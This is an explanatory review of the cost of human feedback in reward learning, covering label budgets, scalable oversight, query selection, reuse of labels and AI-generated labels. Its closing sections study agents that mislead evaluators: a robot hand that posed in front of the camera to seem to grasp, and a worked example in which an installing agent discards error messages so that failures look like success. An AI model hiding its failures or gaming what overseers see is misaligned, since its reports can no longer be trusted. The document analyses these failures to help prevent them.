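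Training takes a larger share of the cost when many experts each do a little. In the invented example of the technical reports, a hundred experts could finish the 5,000 hours of judging in little more than a week. Training each of them for two hours would cost $10,000, compared with $100 for one expert. The developers would also have to find a hundred suitable people. For their test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited only experts who had at least four years' experience and passed a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

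Checking can add more to the cost than training does. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well software finds relevant text and images, annotators spent an average of 10 minutes on each question and a second person spent 4 minutes checking it, which added 40% to the labour. *DRBench Pro* (2026) used a stricter procedure, in which two people independently decided whether a research report met a given requirement and a third settled any disagreement. The 3,695 decisions therefore took at least 7,390 labels. If developers used this procedure for the technical reports, and the first two experts disagreed 29% of the time, each final label would take 2.29 hours on average and the labour cost would rise from $250,000 to about $570,000.

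Even free labels can add little if nobody checks them. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons from public sources to a small, carefully selected set, and the reward model hardly improved. When people judged verified pairs again without help from language models, their answers matched the verified ones 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Looking facts up takes time, but these figures suggest that skipping it makes labels less accurate.

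Delay matters because labels have to match the agent's current behaviour. An Atari agent trained for only a day, so if a contractor started late, the agent could spend much of its training learning from an outdated reward model. For language models, the wait is usually much longer. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, describes a typical small contract with a data company, worth about $500,000. The company delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer can expect to throw away more of the data in the first weeks than later, while the two sides are still refining the instructions. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

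Companies may have to book evaluators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead, and can't easily postpone the work if the model isn't ready. Labels that a team can't use quickly may no longer suit its newest model. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a finished model. If a team discards a fifth of the labels it buys, each usable label costs 25% more than the contract price.

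### Scalable oversight as a problem of cost

A year before the Atari experiments, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the name scalable oversight to the problem of supervising an agent when good evaluations are expensive. Suppose that the true reward of a cleaning robot is its owner's verdict after a detailed inspection. The robot does far more during training than the owner can inspect. The share of its work that people can judge is

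share judged = budget / (number of outputs × time per judgment × hourly wage)

If the agent that writes technical reports produced a million of them during training, judging them all would cost $50 million. The budget of $250,000 would cover 0.5% of them, which is almost the same share as in the Atari experiments but would cost about 7,000 times as much.

For the rest of its work, the agent needs a guide that is easier to obtain. The cleaning robot might learn that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result of a detailed inspection. It might then learn that the owner usually says yes when no dirt is visible. Each substitute is easier to obtain than the one before, but less reliable. If the robot sweeps the mess under the rug, no dirt is visible, and the owner may well say that the room is clean.

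Amodei and colleagues turned this into a research problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward for only some of its steps or runs. An agent that ignores the rest will generally learn very slowly. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if someone had judged every run. As a first experiment, they suggested simple balancing tasks in which the agent sees its reward in a random 10% of runs. One solution they proposed was to use a reward model for the steps or runs that nobody had judged.

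They also hoped that rare but reliable inspections would discourage the robot from hiding the mess. The robot uses its owner's everyday reactions to predict how an inspection will go. If it hides the mess, those reactions become a poor guide, and it loses information it would otherwise get easily. This argument works only if inspections find what is under the rug, so it depends on good judgments being correct, even though they are scarce.

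A larger budget doesn't help if people can't respond fast enough. Amodei and colleagues considered having a person approve risky actions before an agent takes them, but noted that the agent might act too often or too quickly for anyone to keep up. The agent would also have to identify which actions were risky enough to need approval, and find something safe to do while it waited.

The cost of judging also limits what people gain from fast AI systems after training. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the average time needed if a professional has an AI model do a task, reviews the result, and redoes the work whenever it is worse than a professional's:

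expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand

Here w is the share of cases in which the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, w was 39%. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, but with review and corrections the process was only 1.12 times as fast as doing the work by hand. Better models need fewer corrections, but people still have to check their work. By the same formula, a model as fast as GPT-5 whose work never needed redoing would make the process only about 3.6 times as fast as working by hand if people still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

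Later accounts of scalable oversight vary in how much they focus on cost. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps close to the original meaning, defining it as the ability to supervise models effectively with "limited resources and bandwidth". *AI Alignment* names two sources of the problem, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a version in which people have preferences that are hard for them to work out but easy for an AI system. Developers with more money can buy more correct labels if evaluators are slow but reliable, but they only get more labels with the same mistakes if evaluators can't recognise bad work even after an hour of study.

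## Reducing the number of human labels

Developers have good reason to collect fewer labels when each one takes an hour of an expert's time instead of a few seconds of a contractor's. One way to do this is to choose the clips for labelling deliberately rather than at random.

### Choosing which clips to compare

A human label adds little if the reward model can already predict which of two clips the person will prefer. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for pairs on which their three reward models disagreed. Their software drew ten times as many pairs as the contractors would see. Each reward model estimated the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the software kept the pairs with the widest spread of estimates.

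Suppose the three networks put this probability at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair. At least two of them must be wrong, and a label will help to correct them. If all three put it at 0.5 for another pair, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the networks may be right that the clips are equally good. Entropy-based selection depends only on how uncertain the average prediction is, so it ranks the two pairs equally and may use many labels on ties.

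Selecting clips by disagreement did not work well in practice. Christiano and colleagues got better results on some tasks when they chose clips at random. They had called their method a crude approximation and thought that the software should ideally estimate how useful each answer would be. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found that the method did no better than random selection on Atari games and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they went back to choosing clips at random.

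*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers an explanation: the clips on which reward models disagree often show situations that the current policy rarely gets into. A robot that has learned to stand may no longer fall over, but the reward models can still disagree about which kind of fall is worse. A label comparing two falls makes the reward model more accurate overall but does little to help the robot walk. The paper proposes asking about behaviour closer to what the agent is doing now. This may have a drawback, because McKinney and colleagues found that a reward model trained mostly on clips of good running worked poorly for training a new agent, which starts out flailing.

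Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, let uncertainty influence what the agent does as well as which clips it asks about. Their agent learns to predict how its environment will respond to actions. Before each move it imagines hundreds of short plans, typically 7 or 11 steps long, and looks for one with a high score:

plan score = Σ γ^t × (r + λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂) + γ^H × (V + λ₃u₃)

The sum runs over the H steps of the plan, r is the predicted reward at step t, and V is the predicted reward after the plan ends. The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ measure the uncertainty in the networks' predictions of the reward, the environment's response and V. The software adjusts the weights λ during training, and γ is the usual discount on later rewards. The agent therefore seeks situations where the predicted reward is high but the predictions are uncertain, and the clips for labelling come from these situations.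 Once the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows a learned policy.

To choose the questions, the software gives each candidate pair a second kind of score:

query score = mean of p + standard deviation of p

Here p is the networks' estimates of the probability that the evaluator prefers the first clip. The software ranks candidate pairs from everything the agent has done, whereas earlier methods ranked only a small batch. The pair with estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.83, but a pair whose estimates are all 0.99 scores 0.99. The rule can therefore favour a pair whose label the networks already predict confidently, even though that label would provide only 0.08 bits of information.

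This may be worthwhile, even though it looks wasteful, because evaluators make fewer mistakes when one clip is clearly better, and a label on good behaviour tells the agent what to aim for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) also favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, though it compares answers from language models. It did as well as or better than methods with a fixed way of choosing answers, with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Choosing the comparisons that teach the reward model most may not produce the best agent.

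Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, with budgets from 500 synthetic labels for closing a door to 10,000 for hammering a nail. Its success rate, averaged over training, was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version without the uncertainty terms or the new query rule and about 61% for two earlier methods. With the planning but not the query rule, the success rate was 69.3%, so the query rule accounts for about half of the gain over the plain version. The benefit of the query rule varied widely between tasks. It raised success from 11% to 36% on sweeping an object into a hole, but added less than two percentage points on closing a door. On opening a door, entropy-based selection reduced success to 0.1%.

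Even 10,000 of these labels, which contained no human mistakes, produced only 30% success at hammering. Methods without planning did better than UBP2 when the agent had to learn from camera images of a running robot. The evidence so far suggests that choosing questions well can save a useful share of the labels on some tasks, but that developers can't rely on this saving.

### Reusing experience and old labels

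Reusing the agent's past experience can also make each label more useful. In the robot experiments of 2017, the agent learned from each batch of experience and then discarded it. *PEBBLE* (2021) stores all of the agent's experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes. A new label on two clips can therefore change what the agent learns from thousands of earlier steps.

PEBBLE also has the agent explore before the first comparisons, so fewer labels are used on random movements. Both ideas became common, and later methods often use PEBBLE as their starting point. But PEBBLE still needs more labels for each new task.

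In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to train an agent on a new task without collecting any human labels for it. They collected 100 human comparisons for each of two or three earlier tasks, such as closing a window or opening a door. They also trained a neural network to summarise how the two clips in a pair differ, leaving out details specific to the task. When the agent practises the new task, the software matches each new pair of clips to old pairs with similar differences. It then labels the new pair by a weighted vote of the old pairs' labels, in which closer matches count for more.

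In one example, the software matched a pair of clips of an arm sweeping an object to a pair from the window task, because the better clip in each pair showed a more efficient approach. It matched a different sweeping pair to a pair from the door task, where the comparison depended on whether the arm had properly engaged the object.

Some of these borrowed labels are bound to be wrong, so the software gives each one a weight:

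weight = (share of votes for the winning answer) × exp(−e / ē)

The error e is high when the new pair differs in a way the network did not see in training, and ē is the average error for the old pairs. If 80% of the votes agree and e equals ē, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29. If e is three times ē, the weight falls to 0.04.

In simulation, agents trained this way did about as well as agents that learned the new task from synthetic labels, and sometimes better. Their performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points when the old labels came from a different robot. Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on a real robot arm, which stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. With PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw movements instead of learned summaries, the arm succeeded at stacking twice and at the container task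 once. The gap is wide, though ten attempts per task is a small sample.

A third method in the comparison did poorly even though it received 100 further human labels on the new task. Its original version had used about 10,000 labels from ten earlier tasks, so the small number of old labels in this comparison probably hurt it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PrefO2O has a different weakness: it works only if people want much the same things from the old tasks and the new one. If a new task requires gentleness and none of the earlier ones did, the old labels give no information about that preference.

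Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many tasks so that it can perform a new one without retraining. For the new task, the network receives at most three labelled trajectories as part of its input, much as a language model receives a prompt, and uses them to choose its actions.

Three trajectories can contain many labels, however. In one test, an agent searches a dark room for an unknown goal in 100 steps. In one version of the method, the examples compare two possible actions at every step, so a single trajectory contains 100 judgments. The network did less well when it was given comparisons of whole trajectories instead. The program that supplied the step-by-step labels also had information about how good each action would be for a perfect player, which few human evaluators would have.

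With those labels, the network did better on a robot-arm task than a competing method trained on true rewards and examples of the best action. But the new tasks differed only in the position of the target that the arm had to reach, and Dong and colleagues assume that new tasks resemble the training tasks in this way. They also describe their method as spreading a similar total number of labels over many tasks, so a developer with only one task to teach would save no labels.

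*Robometer*, the general reward model for robots, gets its comparisons from recordings that already exist, with nobody judging pairs of clips. It draws on more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot, as well as of people, and builds comparisons in three ways:

- Given two recordings of the same task, the software marks the expert's as better than a failed attempt, or the one that got further as better than the other.
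- Given recordings of two different tasks and the instruction for one of them, it marks the recording that matches the instruction as better.
- It plays part of an expert's recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and marks the original as better.

On average, Robometer's rankings of runs correlated 14% better with the correct order than earlier models' rankings. Robometer was also 32% better at telling successful runs from the rest. In tests on real robots, policies trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

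The recordings still contain human judgment, since someone had to perform the tasks well and separate the failures from the successes. The software also treats an expert's progress as steady from the first frame to the last, so a pause counts as much as a useful movement. Its comparisons mostly show whether a robot is getting the task done, with little about which of two successful runs people would rather watch or work beside. Those preferences are hard to learn without asking people.

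### Written feedback

In the 2018 Atari experiments, demonstrations supplied some of the information that comparisons leave out. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written criticism could do something similar for language models.

The "experts" in this study were stronger AI models. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each text and scored it. A grader built from the smaller model learned from the critiques and supplied the reward in training. Ye and Benton call the grader's output a proxy reward because it stands in for the expert's verdict.

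They first let the expert score every text in training, which took on the order of 100,000 scores. This raised the average score by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of this improvement the proxy could deliver:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Ye and Benton updated the grader in two ways. In the first, a strong model turned the critiques into written grading rules and added them to the grader's instructions. After every 50 training steps, the expert scored 100 new texts. A clear drop in the expert's scores was taken as a sign of over-optimisation, meaning that the model in training was learning to get higher scores from the grader while the quality of its texts fell. Training then stopped, the expert wrote new critiques, and the grader got new rules. The second way was fine-tuning, which adjusts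 the grader's own parameters until it writes critiques like the expert's. A fine-tuned grader was harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton collected new critiques at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps.

| How the grader learned | Texts | Expert judgments needed | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading rules | Stories | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| Grading rules | Plans | 30 times fewer | up to 35% |
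| Fine-tuning | Stories | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
| Fine-tuning | Stories | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | Plans | 10 times fewer | 100% |

The grading rules helped little with the plans. Haiku 4.5 recovered 39% without any critiques when it graded with the expert's original instructions. Fine-tuning clearly helped on both tasks, and the text of the critiques mattered. When a grader was trained only on the expert's scores, with as many samples as the largest fine-tuning run, the model over-optimised it less than 200 steps after each update. A grader trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both.

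Ye and Benton also tried choosing which texts the expert should criticise when writing grading rules. They picked those on which the grader's repeated marks varied most, or on which its marks differed most from the expert's. Neither method did better than choosing at random, much as in the Atari study.

It is unclear how far these savings would carry over to people. An AI expert can write thousands of critiques without tiring, and even the smallest fine-tuning runs started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If each critique took an hour and cost $50, as in the invented example of the technical reports, the first 3,000 would cost $150,000. People's verdicts may also differ more from one another than one model's repeated verdicts do. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Recovering 100% means that the same expert model rated the results as highly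 as those of direct training, which doesn't show that readers would like the stories.

### Labels from AI models

If a strong AI model can stand in for the expert in an experiment, it can also label clips for actual training. Unlike the programs that produce synthetic labels, a model producing AI labels has no access to the true reward and has to judge what it sees. *Human or Synthetic?* compares the results of spending the same budget on human labels and on AI labels.

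The study trained three small language models on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. It priced a human comparison at $1.30, counting only labour. For the synthetic comparisons, one AI model wrote the conversations and pairs of answers, and another voted 32 times on each pair. Each pair cost about 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries, nearly all of it for the votes. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

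At every budget from $100 to $1,000, models trained on synthetic data did at least as well as those trained on human data. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came with the first few hundred dollars' worth. After that, more data helped little and sometimes made the models worse. One model's answers beat the reference answers 87.6% of the time after $400 of synthetic data, but only 79.4% after $1,000. A single small model wrote all the synthetic examples, so the later examples probably repeated much of what was in the earlier ones.

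Human data improved the models more slowly than synthetic data but kept helping as more was added. At $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries. One model's best result was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Another model fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human comparisons, and needed about 6,000 to return to 41%. Splitting a $13,000 budget between the two sources generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better one.

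An AI judge decided all these comparisons, and its preferences may resemble those of the AI models that produced the synthetic data. To check the judge, two of the researchers judged 50 pairs per task themselves. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one researcher on 72% of pairs and with the other on 76%, while the researchers agreed with each other on 80%. On summaries, the corresponding figures were 78%, 66% and 60%. The judge therefore agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other, but 100 pairs are too few to rule out a modest bias.

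The human and synthetic data contained different conversations and answers, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of who did the labelling. The source of the human data mattered a great deal. One dataset used votes on Reddit comments to infer people's preferences, and training on it made all three models less helpful than no training at all. The synthetic data came from small models, and using stronger models to write and judge the answers might raise the level at which the data stops helping.

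A model that replaces human judges of robot clips has to interpret images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested small vision-language models, which take both images and text, on seven simulated tasks for a robot arm. The models compared images from different stages of a task and gave 10,000 answers per task. On most tasks they beat random guessing and their labels could speed up learning, but on some their accuracy was close to chance.

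Part of the problem was the order of the images. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored the order would pick the second image half the time. On four of the tasks, the models picked it at least 80% of the time. Ignoring the rare "no preference" answers, this means that the model chose the second image both times for at least 60% of the pairs, and one of those two answers had to be wrong. Accuracy on these tasks could not have exceeded about 70%, even if every other answer was correct. Developers can detect this bias by asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers, but this doubles the cost.

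*PRIMT* (2025) compared AI labels with those of human experts. Vision models were generally more accurate when two runs looked clearly different, while language models, working from descriptions, did better when the runs differed in how they progressed over time. The system therefore combines both kinds of model. Clips tend to look more alike as an agent improves, so vision models are probably least reliable late in training.

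Wang and colleagues also tested labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and found that these matched the true reward less often than the labels their own method had transferred from other tasks. They report that GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the earlier tasks involved a different robot. This is puzzling, because GPT-4o judged only images of the new task, so the source of the old labels should not have affected it. Both GPT-4o and the small vision models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so these tests are weak evidence of how well the best current models would judge robots.

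*R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model for the easier task of comparing finished policies. It shows the model pairs of videos that start from the same situation and randomises the order within each pair, so a tendency to choose the second video can't favour either policy. R2S-Eval then ranks the policies with the Bradley-Terry model. The vision-language model's mistakes matter less here than in training, because no agent is learning to exploit them.

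All of these methods rely on the human judgments they reuse or imitate being right. The contractors of 2018, for example, valued hitting the ball in Pong over scoring points. Reward models trained on their labels would all have learned to reward hits, so selection by disagreement among the models would not have revealed this mistake. Recalculating old rewards would have applied the same preference to everything the agent had done, and transfer could have carried it into another ball game. An AI judge costs only a cent or two per label, but it might well repeat the mistake if it learned its standards from the same people.

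## When bad behaviour looks good to the evaluator

In 2017 OpenAI used people's comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the camera. In the video it appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators approved.

The agent did not need to intend to deceive anyone, or to know that there was a camera or that someone was watching. Early in training, an agent moves more or less at random, and in some clips the hand happens to line up with the object. An evaluator will prefer such a clip to one of a hand waving in empty space. The reward model learns to predict this choice, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the same movements more likely. A real grasp would have received the same approval, but it requires the hand to close on the object in the right place, so the agent was probably more likely to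 find the easier position first.

A reward model that receives the exact positions of the fingers and the object can in principle distinguish a real grasp from one that only looks real in the picture, but the labels don't train it to score the two differently.

OpenAI fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. It described the case in a few sentences and an animation, but did not report how many runs went wrong, how many clips misled the evaluators, or how well the hand grasped objects afterwards. The case therefore shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is. The problem was fairly easy to fix because the researchers noticed it and knew what information was missing from the video.

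### Four sources of error

An agent can end up with a wrong reward for several reasons, which call for different remedies. An evaluator may press the wrong key by mistake. An evaluator may also misunderstand the goal. The contractors judging Pong saw the game clearly and reported their preferences accurately, but they valued hitting the ball over scoring points, which wasn't what the researchers wanted. Even when all the labels are correct, the reward model may generalize from them incorrectly. This is how agents came to exploit frozen reward models in the Atari experiments of 2018.

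The evaluators who judged the robot hand made none of these mistakes. They knew the hand was supposed to grasp the object, and they drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading view.

Some simple checks can tell these errors apart. If a person sees the same pair of clips again and changes their answer, one of the answers was probably a slip. Asking evaluators what they were looking for can reveal a misunderstood goal. New labels on the agent's current behaviour can expose a faulty reward model, because its predictions will disagree with them. All three checks would have missed the problem with the robot hand, which a second camera would have revealed. The evaluators would probably have repeated their answers and given sensible reasons for them, and the reward model would have predicted those answers correctly.

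### Why more labels correct slips but not false impressions

Suppose that an evaluator who never slips would prefer the first of two clips with probability P, and that slips reverse each answer with probability e. The recorded answers then favour the first clip with probability

P′ = (1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P)

which can be rearranged as

P′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (P − 0.5)

As long as e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so slips pull the preference towards an even split but can't reverse it. A preference of 90% becomes 82% if slips reverse 10% of the answers, and 66% if they reverse 30%.

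More labels can therefore recover the right order. If everyone would prefer the same clip but slips reverse 30% of the answers, the majority of 101 labels is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. But slips increase the number of labels needed to detect a slight preference. If slips reverse a fraction e of the answers, that number grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with no slips, it takes about 1.6 times as many labels when e is 10% and about 6 times as many when e is 30%.

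Slips also make two clips seem closer in value than they are. In the Bradley-Terry model, if people prefer one clip 90% of the time, the gap between the clips' total rewards is 2.2. If they prefer it 66% of the time, the gap is only 0.66. The software can correct for this if the slip rate, e, is known. Christiano and colleagues make this kind of correction by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Half of the random answers happen to be right, so e = 0.05.

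When most evaluators share a false impression, collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference. Suppose one clip shows a clumsy but real grasp and another shows the hand placed neatly in front of the object, and 80% of people think the second shows the better grasp. With five labels, the majority has about a 6% chance of favouring the real grasp. With 101 labels, it has almost no chance.

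### Judging what the evaluator cannot see

Lang and colleagues worked out what happens in general when evaluators have only a partial observation of the agent's behaviour, which means a view that leaves out facts on which its quality depends. In their model, the agent sees everything, while the evaluator sees only a video from one angle, say, or a log file. The evaluator cares about what really happened and knows that the view is incomplete. They therefore consider each run that could have produced the view, decide how likely it is, and judge the view by its expected value:

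apparent total = Σ (probability the evaluator gives to a run) × (true total reward of that run)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and a hand in front of the object is worth 0. If the evaluator sees the fingers overlap the object in both runs and thinks a grasp is 90% likely in each, both runs appear to be worth 9.

The evaluator chooses between two views according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the total reward each appears to have. Standard training software treats these choices as judgments of the true totals, but the reward it fits to them recovers differences in the apparent totals. Given enough labels, the reward model learns how good each run looks to the evaluator, and the agent learns to behave in whatever way looks best.

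Lang and colleagues argue that the same problem affects methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. One of these is direct preference optimization, which is commonly used for language models.

The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the current policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. If only 30% of the runs that look like grasps were real, an evaluator who knew this would give each of them an apparent total of 3. That is too low for the real grasps and too high for the fake ones, but right on average. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy's apparent and true performance are always equal under these conditions, even if the evaluator sees nothing. They consider the conditions unrealistic, but the result helps to explain the failure. The agent gains from a misleading view when evaluators' beliefs about the hidden part don't match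 what the policy does.

There is some evidence that people's labels depend on how capable they believe the agent is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed the car on the same route, driving fast in one clip and cautiously in the other, always within the law. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. The group that saw the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips.

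The difference between these groups was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each). Neither group differed significantly from a third that had watched no video. The analysis included only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. The experiment concerned beliefs about the car's ability, so it is only indirect evidence about facts that a camera doesn't show.

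Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators typical runs of the current policy before they label clips, so that their beliefs match what the agent can do. They warn that someone could manipulate the labels by choosing the runs selectively. For the robot hand, even typical runs would have helped little if the evaluators had watched them from the same camera angle.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

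Lang and colleagues measure how far an evaluator misjudges a run with two quantities:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent total − true total)

underestimation error = max(0, true total − apparent total)

If a run looks better than it is, it has an overestimation error and its underestimation error is zero. The reverse is true if it looks worse than it is. Averaging each error over all the runs a policy produces shows how much evaluators overrate and underrate that policy.

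They then define two faults by comparing a policy with the best one according to the true reward. One is deceptive inflation, in which evaluators rate the policy above the best one and also overrate it more than they overrate the best one. The name describes the effect on evaluators and doesn't imply that the agent intends it.

A policy shows overjustification if it performs worse than the best policy but evaluators underrate it less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the adviser learns more about the work, but the work suffers.

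Their main theorem is that if the best policy isn't the one that looks best to the evaluator, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same view and that there are unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that evaluators choose by apparent totals, as described above, but that the software treats them as if they saw everything.

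The proof is short. For any run, the apparent total minus the true total equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The same is true of the averages for a policy:

apparent performance − true performance = average overestimation − average underestimation

When training replaces the truly best policy with the one that looks best, apparent performance rises and true performance falls. The gap between them equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with better apparent performance, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with worse true performance.

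The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or how often this happens. If the easiest way to look good is to do the task well, training can still produce the best policy. Evaluators' misjudgments also don't always mean the agent has chosen badly. Lang and colleagues give examples in which the agent makes the best choice although evaluators overrate it, and others in which it makes a worse choice although they underrate it.

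The theorem also assumes that evaluators weigh all the possibilities sensibly, and Lang and colleagues expect real people to cause problems at least as bad. In some cases, though, no way of answering would help. One of their abstract examples can be applied to the robot hand. Suppose that a real attempt to grasp the object sometimes drops it in full view, while holding the hand in front of the object always looks like a grasp. If evaluators prefer what looks like a grasp to a visible drop, the agent does best by faking, because faking never produces a visible drop. If they prefer the visible drop, the agent learns to drop the object, so a real attempt is not the best choice in either case.

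### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log file. After installing the driver for a graphics card, the agent can stop or try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the card. If it tries, it can log errors as usual or add an instruction that discards them. The log shows a successful installation either way. But if the installation fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the driver.

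When the evaluator sees only the message about the driver, they suspect with probability h that the agent has hidden a failure. They penalise hidden failures by r more than visible ones.

| What happens | What the log shows | True total | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops after the driver | driver installed | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA installation succeeds | driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
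| CUDA installation fails visibly | driver installed, error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installation fails, error hidden | driver installed | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |

The apparent total of the ambiguous log is the average of 1 and −4 − r, weighted by the evaluator's suspicion. A hidden failure looks better than a visible one when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the agent gains from hiding errors unless the evaluator thinks there is at least an 83% chance that a silent log hides a failure. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%, because an evaluator who minds hidden failures more needs less suspicion to mark down a silent log. The chance of a successful installation doesn't affect the threshold, since the two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails.

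The next table gives each policy's average results in two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested, both with r = 1. In the first, the installation succeeds half the time and h is 50%. In the second, it succeeds a tenth of the time and h is 90%.

| Policy after installing the driver | First case: true | First case: apparent | Second case: true | Second case: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
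| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should install CUDA and log any errors, but discarding them looks better to the evaluator. Half of its attempts fail, and each hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2. The evaluator therefore overestimates the agent by 1.5 on average, compared with zero for the honest policy, so this is deceptive inflation.

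In the second case, the installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop. The evaluator is suspicious enough that hiding errors no longer benefits the agent, but also suspects an agent that has sensibly stopped. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show in the log that it has nothing to hide. This behaviour, called overjustification, reduces the underestimation from 5.4 to zero but also lowers the true result from 1 to −2.5.

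The evaluator can't solve the second case by being less suspicious. Discarding errors always looks better than stopping, because it leaves either the same log as stopping or a record of success. As h rises, the agent switches from hiding its errors to making a pointless attempt in the open.

In another example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log shows an error if the NumPy installation fails and nothing about NumPy if it succeeds. The agent can also request a detailed log, which proves that the installation worked, but the evaluator would rather not see it. Success adds 5 points, failure subtracts 1, and the detailed log subtracts 1 when the installation succeeds. With an even chance of success, installing NumPy without the detailed log is best. On average, it is worth 2 points more than stopping after Python, while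 installing it with the detailed log is worth only 1.5 more.

But the quiet installation can never look best to the evaluator, because it leaves the same log as stopping when it succeeds and an error when it fails. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is more than 30% likely to mean success, the agent stops after Python and gets credit for work it hasn't done. Below 30%, it produces the detailed log the evaluator doesn't want. A trusting evaluator who puts the probability at 90% overrates the agent for stopping, and would have slightly underrated it for doing the installation quietly.

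Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the answers of a simulated evaluator and calculated the best policy for each. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, it matched the prediction in all but four of the settings they tried. These experiments confirm the calculations, but they don't show how people would judge such logs.

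### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the problem is that the software is designed as if evaluators saw everything, its designers could specify what evaluators see and what they believe about the rest. The software would then infer a reward that explains the evaluators' answers given those beliefs. For the robot hand, the designers would specify that the evaluators believed they were watching a grasp, and the software would attribute their approval to grasping instead of to the hand's position.

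Lang and colleagues tested this on four cases from the two installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose exact beliefs were available to the software. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of them. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, but in the first of the two CUDA cases above, the resulting policy still hid errors.

It failed there because the evaluator's answers didn't contain enough information to determine the rewards. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has chosen to discard errors. Suppose an evaluator who sees a success thinks both cases are equally likely. Their answers then reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Rewards of 10 for each would produce the same answers as 5 for a success with normal logging and 15 for one with errors discarded. If the software chooses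 the second pair, the agent again has a reason to discard errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

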